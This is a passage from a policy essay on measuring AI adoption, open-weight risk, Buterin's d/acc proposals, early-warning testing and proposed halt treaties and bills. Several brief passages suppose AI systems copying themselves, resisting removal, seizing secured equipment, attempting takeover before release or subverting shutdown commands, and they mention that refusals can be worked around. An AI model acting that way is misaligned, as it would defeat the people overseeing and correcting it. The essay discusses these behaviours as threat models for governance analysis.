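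The national rate also combines small firms with large ones. Ding measures success by whether the technology reaches a small business in the Midwest, so figures by firm size are more useful to him. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that firms with 20 or more workers became more likely to use AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and that 37% of those with 250 or more used it.

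Firms' reasons for not using AI are also useful to Ding. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that more than 60% of service firms in its region now use AI, up from 40% a year earlier. Among the firms that don't, cost was the least common reason. More than a third worried about privacy or security, a similar share worried about accuracy, and roughly a third lacked staff with the skills to use AI well. A subsidy for AI subscriptions would do little for these firms, but the community college training that Ding recommends might help those that lack skilled staff.

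### Other ways to measure use

In an interview with UBS, Ding said he would actively discount surveys because firms interpret the question differently and exaggerate their answers. He prefers to count job postings for machine-learning engineers and similar staff, which show what firms will pay for. He would also count tokens, the small units of text or other data that a model reads and produces. He mentioned work by Microsoft's AI Economy Institute on token use in different countries.

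The Census series supports his complaint about levels, but he goes too far if he means that surveys are useless. Even a badly worded question can show change if it is asked the same way every month and firms keep understanding it similarly. Token counts record what people did without relying on survey answers, but Ding concedes that the use may be wasteful or recreational. An AI agent that tries a task twenty times and fails can also consume more tokens than one that succeeds at once. Companies hold these records, and data on individual firms are hard to get, so a government that wanted to rely on them would need the developers' cooperation or a law requiring it.

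### More code, few more releases

Software is a good place to see whether heavy use of AI leads to more output, because programmers leave a public record of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with records of their AI use. It used a matched event study, which compared developers before and after they took up an AI tool with similar developers who had not. It measured coding activity in commits, the saved changes a programmer makes to a project. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total gain to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

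Much less of this reached users. LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026), a trade-press account of the study, reports that autonomous agents increased lines of code written by 741%, but changes submitted for review by only 65% and software releases by 20%. An MIT Sloan article on the same research, *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), puts the increase in releases at 30%. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total app use.

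Their explanation is that people still have to do the parts of the job that AI does not, and those parts hold up the rest. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one input can replace another, and a value well below 1 means that each is of little use without the other. The usual formula for such a case is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

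where Y is output, A is AI effort and H is human effort. The exponents follow from the 0.25, while the equal weights are only an assumption for illustration. If A and H both start at 1, output is also 1. If AI effort then rises by 180% and human effort stays the same, output rises by about 24%. Even with unlimited AI effort it could not rise by more than 26%. More generous weights for AI would raise the ceiling, but there would still be one until AI took over the human part of the work as well.

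A study in *Science* found a similar gap by training a classifier to recognise Python functions written by AI and running it on more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. According to the summary published with the study's data, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), AI wrote an estimated 29% of Python functions in the United States, and this had raised quarterly output by 3.6%. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* adds that less experienced programmers used AI most, while the gains went to experienced ones. The data stop at the end of 2024, before the current agents. The 3.6% is also not directly comparable with Demirer and colleagues' 180%, which is the gain for people who took up the tools. But in both studies, inferring the effect of AI from the amount of AI-written code would have overestimated that effect several times over.

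### Young workers and the 19% gap

The effect of AI on jobs is harder to measure, because so much else affects hiring. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no economy-wide loss of jobs, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

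The 19% is a difference between two groups, not a share of jobs lost. If employment of the less exposed young workers had grown from 100 to 110, a 19% gap would put the exposed group at about 89. If employment of the less exposed workers had stayed at 100, the exposed group would be at 81.

Critics accept that young workers are struggling but dispute the cause. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). The Harvard economist David Deming, who co-wrote the St. Louis Fed's comparison of surveys, suspects remote work. He notes in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. A New York Fed analysis, also reported by OPB, found companies less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment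 has also risen for young people without degrees, although their jobs are much less exposed to AI.

Deming's point about timing is the most damaging of these. Something other than ChatGPT must have started the decline, though AI may have prolonged it. The gap has widened steadily since the Stanford team first reported it in August 2025, which seems to support AI as the cause, but a constant shortage of junior hires would also widen it for some years as older recruits moved out of the age group. EPI's evidence does less to undermine the Stanford result, because the job market can be bad for all young people and worse for those in exposed occupations. The Stanford team acknowledged in a follow-up report in February, quoted in ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026), that other changes at the time of ChatGPT's release could have produced the divergence.

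Payroll records show who has a job, but not whether the employer uses AI. The Stanford team therefore has to rely on each occupation's exposure to AI, and many exposed jobs are also easy to do from home. Data linking each firm's AI use to its hiring would allow a better test, because researchers could compare firms with similar amounts of remote work and see whether the ones that adopted AI hired fewer junior workers.

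### Proposals to make employers report

Members of Congress have proposed a more direct method, requiring employers to report how AI has affected their staff. In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Warner argued in his office's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025) that "good policy starts with good data". According to CIO Dive, the draft would give public companies and federal agencies 30 days after each quarter to report how many people they had laid off largely because of AI. They would also report posts left unfilled because of AI, hiring due to AI and retraining, according to MeriTalk. The Department of Labor would compile the reports and publish the results. *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026),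 from Rep. Steven Horsford's office, announced a House bill of the same name in June 2026, which he introduced with Sara Jacobs and James Moylan.

The bill would produce figures that no survey now provides, but employers would have to judge causes that economists with millions of payroll records cannot agree on. A company that wants to impress investors may credit AI with cuts it would have made anyway, and one that fears bad publicity may blame the economy. Layoffs may also be a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. Only 4% of service firms in the New York Fed's survey reported laying anyone off because of AI, and the Stanford gap could have come entirely from firms hiring fewer junior workers. The bill does cover unfilled posts, but a firm that no longer plans to hire junior staff may have no vacancy to report.

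Firms would find it easier to report facts, such as which tasks they use AI for and how many people they hired at each level, and leave researchers to determine causes. The Census Bureau may be moving in this direction. In September 2026 it opened another 30 days of public comment on changes to its business survey that concern the economic effects of AI, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026).

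### No gate, and two blind spots

None of these measures requires anyone to approve a model. Adoption statistics cover the use of AI after its release, mostly by employers, who do not decide what developers release. Even the Warner and Hawley bill, which would require companies to report, would leave every model on the market. If the results were bad, the appropriate response would be retraining, better unemployment insurance or help for small firms.

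Ding's thesis is more compatible with pre-approval than this might suggest. He told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that general-purpose technologies take several decades to affect productivity across an economy. A one-month review would therefore matter little. A rule that kept the best models for a few approved customers would do more damage, because it would restrict the spread on which Ding thinks national advantage depends. He also worries that one prominent accident could set adoption back for years, and he told UBS that more prudent regulation of nuclear power might have led some countries to use more of it. Pre-approval that prevented such an accident could therefore speed up diffusion.

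A government could not use adoption statistics to decide whether it needed to pre-approve releases, because they miss rare events. If one user in ten million tried to make a pathogen with a model's help, the national adoption rate would look the same, and that person would be unlikely to report the attempt in a business survey. Use and output could even both be rising just before a disaster.

These measures also miss a model that only its developer uses. An AI company counts as one firm among many in the Census survey, and it presumably answered yes to the question about AI long ago, so its answer would not change if it began using a far more capable system for its own research. Counts of the tokens it sells would not include the ones it uses itself, and employment data would not change until the company began to hire differently. To learn about such a system, a government would have to test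 it or receive a report from someone inside the company.

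## Defensive accelerationists and open-source advocates on testing as early warning

If government testers find that a new model can break into hospital computers, the government can warn the hospitals even if it has no power over the release. This use of testing suits people who expect powerful AI to spread regardless of what governments do. Defensive accelerationists and open-source advocates distrust any office that decides who may have AI, but they have good reason to want early warning of what it can do.

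### Defence without a central authority

The best-known defensive accelerationist is Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the decentralised cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Buterin (2023) wrote *My techno-optimism* in response to effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement urging faster technological progress of almost every kind. He argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. He named his alternative d/acc, where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

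He agreed with the accelerationists that delay does harm, and thought the FDA was far too ready to hold up new drugs. But he regarded AI as unlike earlier inventions because it was a new kind of mind that might overtake people. He argued that some technologies make it easier to attack and others make it easier to protect, and that society should speed up the protective ones in physical infrastructure, biology, computer security and the quality of public information. Good defences also reduce the need for coercion. For example, a country that can make vaccines quickly has less reason to pursue people who spread a disease.

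Buterin (2023) accepted that many technologies can help both attackers and defenders. Fuzzers and other programs that find flaws in software are an example. Whether they favour defence depends largely on who gets them first and how quickly software companies can fix the flaws.

The decentralised part of d/acc comes from Buterin's distrust of plans that give a small group extreme power and rely on it to act wisely. In nine polls he ran on social media, most respondents preferred to delay highly advanced AI by ten years over letting one company, government or international body have it ten years before everyone else. In seven of them, delay won by at least two to one. He concluded that licensing proposals met resistance because people do not want anyone to monopolise AI. However, the polls were small, and respondents chose between monopoly and delay. They were not offered a licence that any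 developer could obtain by passing the same tests, which is closer to how the FDA treats drug companies.

In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen noted that Buterin's essay combined ideas people usually see as in tension, and was not simply a call to stop or to go faster. Others took up the label too. An 80,000 Hours interview page mentions a programme named def/acc at Entrepreneur First, which backs start-ups.

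### Liability for harm

Buterin found the criticism from people worried about AI safety most compelling. They said that his defences would be fine if society had fifty years, but that human-level AI might arrive in three years and superintelligence three years later. Governments would then have to slow dangerous work as well as speed up protective work. In response, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) proposed two policies for a world in which the risk is high and strong AI may be five years away.

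Buterin would start with liability, which lets people who are harmed sue those responsible. Users decide what an AI does, so if they have to pay for damage, they will prefer tools that stay under their control, and developers will want to sell such tools. But some users are anonymous or could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would also hold liable the deployers, which are the companies that offer AI as a service, and the developers who build it. He describes this as a tax on control. People may build things they do not control, but if they keep control, they must use part of it, say 20%, for society's purposes.

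This principle favours open-weight developers, because a developer who publishes a model gives up most control over it. A critic could object that it rewards developers for giving up control of something dangerous. Buterin thinks this problem is manageable because the most powerful models will probably be closed anyway, but that argument weakens as open models catch up.

He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over, for instance by hacking, in the course of a catastrophic act. Every owner of a data centre, laboratory or hospital would then have a reason to secure its equipment, though a rural hospital with no security staff could be both a victim of the attack and a defendant. Courts would need incident investigations to establish how the AI got in and which systems it used. Owners and their insurers would also want to know beforehand what current models can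 break into, so the liability would create customers for capability evaluations without giving the evaluators any power over releases.

Liability avoids a fault Buterin sees in most AI regulation, which fits only the technology of its day. He did not think SB 1047, the Californian bill, threatened open-source AI, since it applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. But within months a Chinese company had trained a leading model, DeepSeek v3, for a reported $6 million. Liability has no such threshold to go out of date, though Buterin acknowledges that it leaves another gap, because nobody can easily sue a military. He thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI disaster.

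### A worldwide brake

If Buterin became convinced that liability was not enough, he would prepare a "soft pause", a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. He expects that this would give people time to prepare and could decide whether they win a fast contest with a runaway AI.

In the more advanced version, manufacturers would build a trusted chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer devices. Every week the chip would need signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. If any signature was missing, the hardware would stop. The same signatures would serve every machine in the world, so the bodies could not keep one data centre running without keeping all the others running. Random inspections would check that the chips were in place.

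Buterin opposes central control, but his scheme involves a good deal of it. He can answer that the three signatories could not favour one company over another, as a licensing office can, because they could only say yes or no to everyone, including the armed forces. The scheme does not examine individual models, so it is not a deployment gate, but it makes all large-scale computing depend on permission that three institutions renew each week. One of them could threaten to withhold its signature to win a concession on something else. Buterin claims that the mechanism would do developers little harm until a crisis, but this assumes that the bodies sign reliably.

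Requiring all three signatures also makes false alarms more likely than missed dangers. Suppose the three bodies make mistakes independently. If each has a 2% chance per year of stopping the machines by mistake, the chance of a mistaken pause is about 6% a year. If each has a 30% chance of overlooking a real danger, the chance that all three overlook it is less than 3%. That may be the right balance if the danger is extinction, but a mistaken pause would be very expensive. It would also take AI away from the defenders, who were supposed to use the extra time to build protections.

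Much therefore depends on what the bodies would measure. Buterin describes the trigger only as "warning signs" that near-superintelligent AI is beginning to do things that risk catastrophic damage. He is far more precise about pandemics. In the same post, he imagines a new virus in 2042. Wastewater monitoring had caught two earlier outbreaks, a prediction market now gives a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases, and an update lets pocket air testers detect the virus. People know to put on a mask if the tester beeps and to stay at home if they test positive.

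A comparable list for AI might include a test in which a model copies itself to outside computers and resists removal, or an incident in which a model takes over equipment that its operators had secured. The bodies would have to agree in advance on which results counted, and they would need their own technical staff to tell real findings from the results of badly designed tests. They would also need access to models that companies use internally, because an AI capable of a takeover might attempt one before it is released. The soft pause therefore requires more measurement capacity than the British or American testing body has now, and an international agreement on how to use it.

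Buterin defended the idea against a critic who called it naive without military enforcement. According to Coinlive, he agreed that it would be difficult, but thought it would be easier than other pauses because the hardware enforces it and governments make the key decisions before the dangerous period begins. Deciding early helps because governments may be unable to agree on anything in a crisis, though they would still have to decide then whether to sign.

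### Limits on uses and limits on users

When Senator Bernie Sanders later proposed a halt to building large AI data centres, Buterin replied that the world should prepare the ability to impose such a halt at a critical moment rather than impose one now, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025). He also wanted rules to distinguish very large clusters from consumer hardware.

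Buterin is nevertheless open to slowing AI down. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) argued that superintelligence would be less dangerous in ten years than in three, and less dangerous still in thirty. He favoured a treaty on the most advanced hardware as the least intrusive method, and supported regulation that makes AI laboratories more transparent. He objected to the belief that safety requires one well-meaning developer to get far ahead, arguing that defence becomes hopeless precisely when one actor has powers that nobody else can match. He also cautioned that some safety work makes models more capable, and mentioned critics who say this of evaluations.

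By 2026 Vitalik Buterin was more worried about the politics. He had once given the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, cryptocurrency that it sold for about $500 million. In March he distanced himself from its campaigns. He said that training models to refuse dangerous requests is a weak protection because people can easily work around the refusals, and that governments may then respond by banning open-source systems or backing one approved company. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports that he had put about $40 million into secure hardware and related systems instead.

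In October he nonetheless praised one restriction, the Chinese company Moonshot AI's decision to leave advanced offensive hacking skills out of the training data for its model Kimi 3.1. According to *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*, an article on the Argentine news site iProUP, he thinks limiting what a model can be used for is much less harmful than limiting who may use it, because limits on who may use it could sort people into classes of citizen by nationality and credentials. He added that the world needs as much time as it can get to check old code and verify new code before the most powerful cyberattacks arrive.

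These positions are more compatible than they seem. Removing a refusal from an open-weight model can take little effort because the model still has the skill. Adding a skill that the developer never taught it requires data and expertise, though determined attackers may have both. Removing only the offensive side of a skill is also hard, because a model that cannot exploit a flaw may be worse at judging which flaws a defender needs to fix first.

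At the end of November, Buterin (2026) rejected "plan C" in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Under this plan, safety-minded companies would build dangerous AI as fast as possible, then use their lead to make it safer. He thought this was in practice the same as an openly nationalist race. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) summarises his alternatives, which include spreading defensive tools widely and a "transparent sandbox" that would store parts of a model's weights in different jurisdictions, so that no organisation held them all. A developer's assurance that its model is under control would not satisfy him. He would presumably accept outside testers more readily, provided they did not also decide who gets the model.

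### The open-source case and marginal risk

A licence needs an applicant, which is easy to arrange when a company runs its model on its own servers. But anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and publish the result. Requiring approval for every altered version would impose costs on volunteers and small laboratories that only large companies can afford, while requiring it only for the original would leave later changes unchecked. Open-source advocates fear that regulators would resolve this by banning open weights above some level of capability.

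They also argue that openness improves testing. Anyone with enough hardware can examine published weights, including researchers a company would never invite, and government testers don't need an agreement with the developer. According to iProUP, the British and American testing bodies jointly published an evaluation of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from Moonshot, a Chinese company with no particular reason to cooperate with either body.

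*The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, a June 2026 essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, appeared after the American government restricted Anthropic's new model Fable. Schneier thinks such restrictions miss the problem because capabilities are rising across the whole field, not just in one model. In his view, a ban can at best briefly delay their spread. He wants public funding for open-source models whose origins and biases people can inspect, so that the compromises between speed, intelligence and security are no longer company secrets.

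Advocates judge whether an open model is too dangerous to publish by comparing what people could do with it to what they can already do without it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani, Narayanan and colleagues developed this idea, called marginal risk, in a 2024 paper on the effects of open models. Their method asks an analyst to name a specific threat, establish how far attackers could get with existing tools and what defences already exist, and then show how much the open model adds to the risk. The analyst must also consider how easily defenders could respond, and state the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed existing research on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added.

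Suppose a model gives correct instructions for a dangerous procedure. If a student could find the same instructions in a library in an hour, the model saves only that hour and its marginal risk is small, however alarming the result looks by itself. The marginal risk is much greater if the model also corrects the errors that usually defeat beginners. An evaluator can tell these cases apart by giving one group the model and another only a search engine, then comparing how far they get.

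Whether a new model appears to help attackers can depend on which models it is compared with. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a test of offensive hacking, while the leading closed American models averaged 76.2%, so it would add little for an attacker who could freely use those models. But it also beat GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model until June, so it was an improvement for an attacker limited to open weights. A company that wanted to publish its model would naturally prefer the comparison with closed models.

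### The American decision to monitor

The American government considered restricting open-weight AI models in 2024. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had asked the Commerce Department to study these models, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported that July. The agency assessed their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and other existing technologies. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future.

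The NTIA therefore advised the government to monitor the models by collecting evidence on their capabilities, risks and benefits, deciding which indicators would show that the risk had grown, and keeping enough experts on staff to evaluate them. If the evidence crossed a threshold, the government could consider action, including restrictions on access. Open-source advocates could welcome the lack of immediate restrictions, though people who favoured restrictions could still point to the possibility of tighter rules later.

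The NTIA chose to build its capacity to measure risks and postponed the question of whether to restrict releases. This was a reasonable response to weak evidence, but the plan had a flaw specific to open models. By the time the evidence crosses the threshold for action, the model that crossed it may already be on thousands of computers, and a restriction can then apply only to later models. Monitoring would have to detect the trend early enough for the government to act before the dangerous release. In January 2025, before this could be tested, President Trump revoked the order that had commissioned the work.

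### How much warning time there is

People who expect AI capabilities to spread can make practical use of the time before they do. Warning time is the time between when the government learns of a capability and when people who would misuse it get access to it. If attackers wait for an open-weight equivalent, the warning time is the government's period of early access plus the lag between the closed model's release and the open model's release.

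Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated this lag at about four months in May 2026. A month later, Schneier put it more loosely at less than a year. The July results on ExploitBench suggest that the lag may be longer for hacking than for AI in general, as the open-model score of 32.2% is well short of the closed-model score of 76.2%. But that gap can't be converted into months without knowing when closed models scored 32.2%, and they may have improved quickly since.

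Attackers' capabilities may also lag less than the models do. A model works inside a harness, ordinary software that gives it tools and divides a task into steps. Schneier describes how a Prague company used a much smaller and cheaper model with a more sophisticated harness to reproduce the few hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos that outsiders could verify. Building a harness does not require a data centre. A government that watches only for the next large open-weight model may therefore not notice when the capability it is worried about arrives.

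For an illustration, let the government and the defenders get a model 30 days before release, the length of the access period in Executive Order 14409. Take Epoch's four months as 120 days. Assume that testers find the dangerous capability on the first day and tell the defenders at once. If defenders need P days to patch their systems and the warning time is W, they are exposed for

max(0, P − W) days.

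An equivalent open-weight model arrives on day 150, but some attackers may get the closed model to help them from its release on day 30.

| What attackers use | Warning time | Patching takes 90 days | Patching takes 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open-weight equivalent | 150 days | No exposure, 60 days to spare | 30 days of exposure |
| The closed model from release day | 30 days | 60 days of exposure | 150 days of exposure |

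Early access makes no difference if attackers wait for open weights and patching takes 90 days, because defenders would finish in time even if they started on release day. In the other three cases, 30 days of early access shortens the exposure by 30 days. Cutting the patching time from 180 days to 90 shortens it more, except in the upper row, where it removes the remaining 30 days of exposure, as another month of early access would.

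These assumptions are generous to the defenders. If testers take three weeks to find the capability, only nine days of early access are left. Defenders do not all patch on the same day, and a published patch can show attackers where the flaw was. Patching quickly also has risks. In November 2026, Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*, a weekly newsletter on AI, that cyber incidents were rising and that some organisations said the need to patch quickly had crashed their systems. He was plainly sceptical of these explanations, but a hospital still has to test a patch before installing it on equipment that patients depend on.

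The second row of the table is probably too pessimistic about how soon attackers would get a closed model's full abilities. The developer can refuse suspicious requests, watch for patterns of misuse and suspend accounts, so attackers would not get them on the first day. Evaluators would also need to test how much protection these safeguards give. If they tested the model only with its safeguards switched off, defenders would learn what abilities to prepare for but not how soon attackers would have them.

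Buterin is optimistic about the longer run. In his reply to *AI 2027*, he argued that if everyone has good tools for finding flaws, software companies will run them before each release, and critical code will end up with very few flaws to exploit. Attackers would have the advantage only while they alone had the tools. He conceded that many security experts are less hopeful. Even if he is right about new code, decades of old code would still need to be checked, and warning time is most valuable for that work.

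Some defences take much longer than 180 days to put in place. Buterin roughly estimates that better indoor air could cut the transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate notice of infection by 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. If each infected person would otherwise infect 15 others, that number would fall below 1 and the outbreak would die out. But no country could refit its buildings in the five months between a test result and an open-weight release. In biology, a warning can prompt suppliers to tighten their checks on orders, but the larger protections have to be in place already, which is the best argument for the accelerating half of d/acc.

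Changing the world's encryption is also slow. In early December 2026, three American security agencies and eight large companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, urged organisations to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported the warnings while the details were still unclear. They may prove to be a very large-scale example of testing as early warning. But they would come too late for messages that an attacker had already copied, because new encryption would not protect those.

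Mowshowitz added that discoveries of this kind could be terrifying if closed American models did not have a large lead. This is a weakness in the open-source position, because most of the 150 days in the example come from the lag that open-source developers are trying to shorten. If they eliminated the lag, defenders would have only the 30 days of early access, and only if the developer chose to grant it.

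### Early access for defenders

Anthropic has already tried giving defenders a head start. Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, it gave its model Mythos to selected organisations but withheld it from the public because it considered Mythos too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Schneier on Security, the organisations found and patched many flaws in their own software. Fable, a constrained version of Mythos, was released to the public on 9 June, so the first participants had roughly six to ten weeks with Mythos before that release.

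The participants repaired real flaws, but it is unclear how much warning time they gained. Schneier called the announcement "obviously self-serving" and noted that few outsiders could check the company's claims. He also reported that a British group found OpenAI's latest model, which was already public, to be just as powerful as Mythos. If that is right, attackers did not have to wait for Mythos or an open-weight copy of it, and the participants were responding to a danger that already existed. A public testing body with access to both models could have told hospitals and software companies whether they were already at risk.

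Early access also discriminates between users, which is what Buterin most dislikes. Someone has to choose the participants, and the obvious choices are large companies with good security teams. These companies can protect many others by repairing common software, but a small hospital with an unusual old system has to wait. A short head start is easier to reconcile with d/acc than permanent restrictions are, particularly if the participants include the volunteers who maintain widely used open-source programs. But if the AI company or the government kept extending the head start, the scheme would turn into the tiered access that Buterin fears.

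Testing for early warning also has to produce more detailed results than testing for a licence. A licensing office needs to know whether a model is too dangerous to release, while a software company needs to know which of its programs the model broke into, how it did so, and which flaw to repair first. Those details are dangerous if they leak, so testers have to deliver them privately and quickly to people they may never have dealt with before. Even a government with excellent evaluators could give almost no warning if nobody had arranged for a hospital's suppliers to receive the results.

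### Weights that nobody can recall

The main objection to relying on measurement for open models is that developers cannot recall published weights after an incident is reported. If an open-weight model helps someone attack a power company, the developer can fix the next version, but the attackers will still have the old one. Monitoring after release, which the NTIA relied on, can then only help the defenders.

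Advocates of open weights reply that a model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models already pose. If the attackers could have done the same with a closed model, or with an older open one and a better harness, a recall would have achieved little. On this view, the permanence of publication matters only in proportion to that added risk. The argument is persuasive for a model that trails well behind the others, and it usefully requires critics to say what attackers can now do that they could not do before.

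This argument is less persuasive when the open model only matches a closed one. An attacker who uses a closed model leaves records with the company and may lose access partway through, but no company monitors an open-weight model running on a private computer. The open model can therefore pose a higher risk at the same test score, and a fair estimate of the risk it adds has to include the loss of that supervision.

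Assessments of marginal risk can also miss a large change that comes in small steps. Suppose each new open model makes attackers 10% more effective than the last. No single release looks alarming, but after ten of them attackers are about 2.6 times as effective as at the start. To catch this, evaluators can also compare each model with what was available on a fixed date, say the beginning of 2024, and ask whether defences have improved as much since then. The NTIA's plan for indicators and thresholds would have allowed such a comparison if the government had kept the same indicators for long enough.

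The objection is strongest if an open-weight model is the first to have a dangerous ability. Defenders would not have had months of notice from a closed model, so their only warning would be whatever early access the developer had offered. Testing before publication therefore matters more for open models than for closed ones, although open-source advocates are the most opposed to making publication depend on it. A developer such as Moonshot could partly resolve this by voluntarily giving testers and defenders the weights 30 days before everyone else. A hospital that needed 180 days to patch would still be exposed for 150 days, as with the closed model, but no company could suspend the attackers' accounts.

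## What halt plans and race plans want from government evaluation

Early warning is useful to people who expect a dangerous model to be built. Advocates of a halt want governments to measure AI to prevent anyone from building one, while advocates of a race want to know how close their rivals are to building one. Both would hire many of the same testers, but each would use the results in ways that the other three camps oppose.

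### Counting operations before a model exists

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's governance team, contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades.

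They would prefer to limit models by capability. But nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training, and a test of the finished model may come too late, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train the next one. The treaty therefore limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which inspectors can estimate in advance.

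The treaty would let developers carry out training runs below 10²² operations without anyone's permission. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer's government would have to report the run beforehand and give the treaty's technical body access to the code and data. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing. The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, with exceptions for uses such as medical technology.

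Capability evaluations play only a supporting part in this plan. The technical body could pause an approved run if monitoring turned up worrying abilities. It would also evaluate models from the middle band to find out whether the limits still work, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. If a capability takes N operations today, it will take

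N / 3ᵗ

operations after t years. A run at the 10²⁴ limit could therefore achieve in two years what takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations now. A single invention can also do this at once. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2.

This is why the treaty also bans research into better training methods, a measure its drafters say they dislike. Tests would help show whether the ban was working. If models trained with the same number of operations kept improving, someone would still be finding better methods.

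The other use of measurement is to check on rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, so neither country would stop without evidence that the other had stopped too. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities, and would then update its register of chips every 90 days. Intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with 10,000 such chips, but finding smaller ones would depend on sales records, police work and whistleblowers.

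The treaty is weakest when a government itself wants to cheat. Any country could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site, but the council that runs the treaty would have to agree unanimously. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own soil. Scher and colleagues rely on each country's own spies to make up for this, and a veto would at least arouse suspicion.

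The draft also rejects the main alternative to a halt, which is to rely on patching and resilience alone. Some attacks, perhaps biological ones, may always take far fewer resources than the defences against them. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may have time to do great damage first. This is a serious objection. The draft is much less persuasive on whether its own plan is achievable, and it acknowledges that the political will for the plan does not exist.

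### A pause until the testers are in place

The American version of a halt plan is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the House bill covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. It would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning such a system, or deploying one that was still unreleased, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports.

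The bill's threshold is ten times the treaty's. The last column of this table shows how long each amount of training would take on the largest cluster the treaty leaves unmonitored, assuming the chips use 8-bit arithmetic at half their maximum speed.

| Operations | What it marks | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | The treaty's monitoring begins | About a week |
| 10²⁴ | The treaty's ban begins | 2 years |
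| 3 × 10²⁴ | Training of DeepSeek-V3 | 6 years |
| 10²⁵ | The bill's pause begins | 20 years |

The treaty would prohibit another model like DeepSeek-V3, while the bill would not pause it. The secretary of the new department would adjust the threshold every year. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the secretary would have to cut the threshold by two thirds each year to keep covering the same capabilities. The secretary would need evidence of what smaller models could do, so the department would also have to test models outside the pause.

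Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would have the department monitor frontier systems at every stage for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting a shutdown command. Removing an ability usually means further training, then another test to check that it is gone. Unless the final text makes an exception for repairs, the ban on modifying covered systems would stop developers from retraining them during the pause.

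Casar said the bill would also immediately halt other dangerous capabilities, naming the ability to develop biochemical weapons or to develop new AI in place of people, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Testers can look for both, at least in part. The permanent ban is harder to apply because it covers any AI able to destroy or disempower humanity, and testers can't run an experiment to find out whether a model could do that. The treaty deals with this by presuming that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, whatever the model turns out to be able to do.

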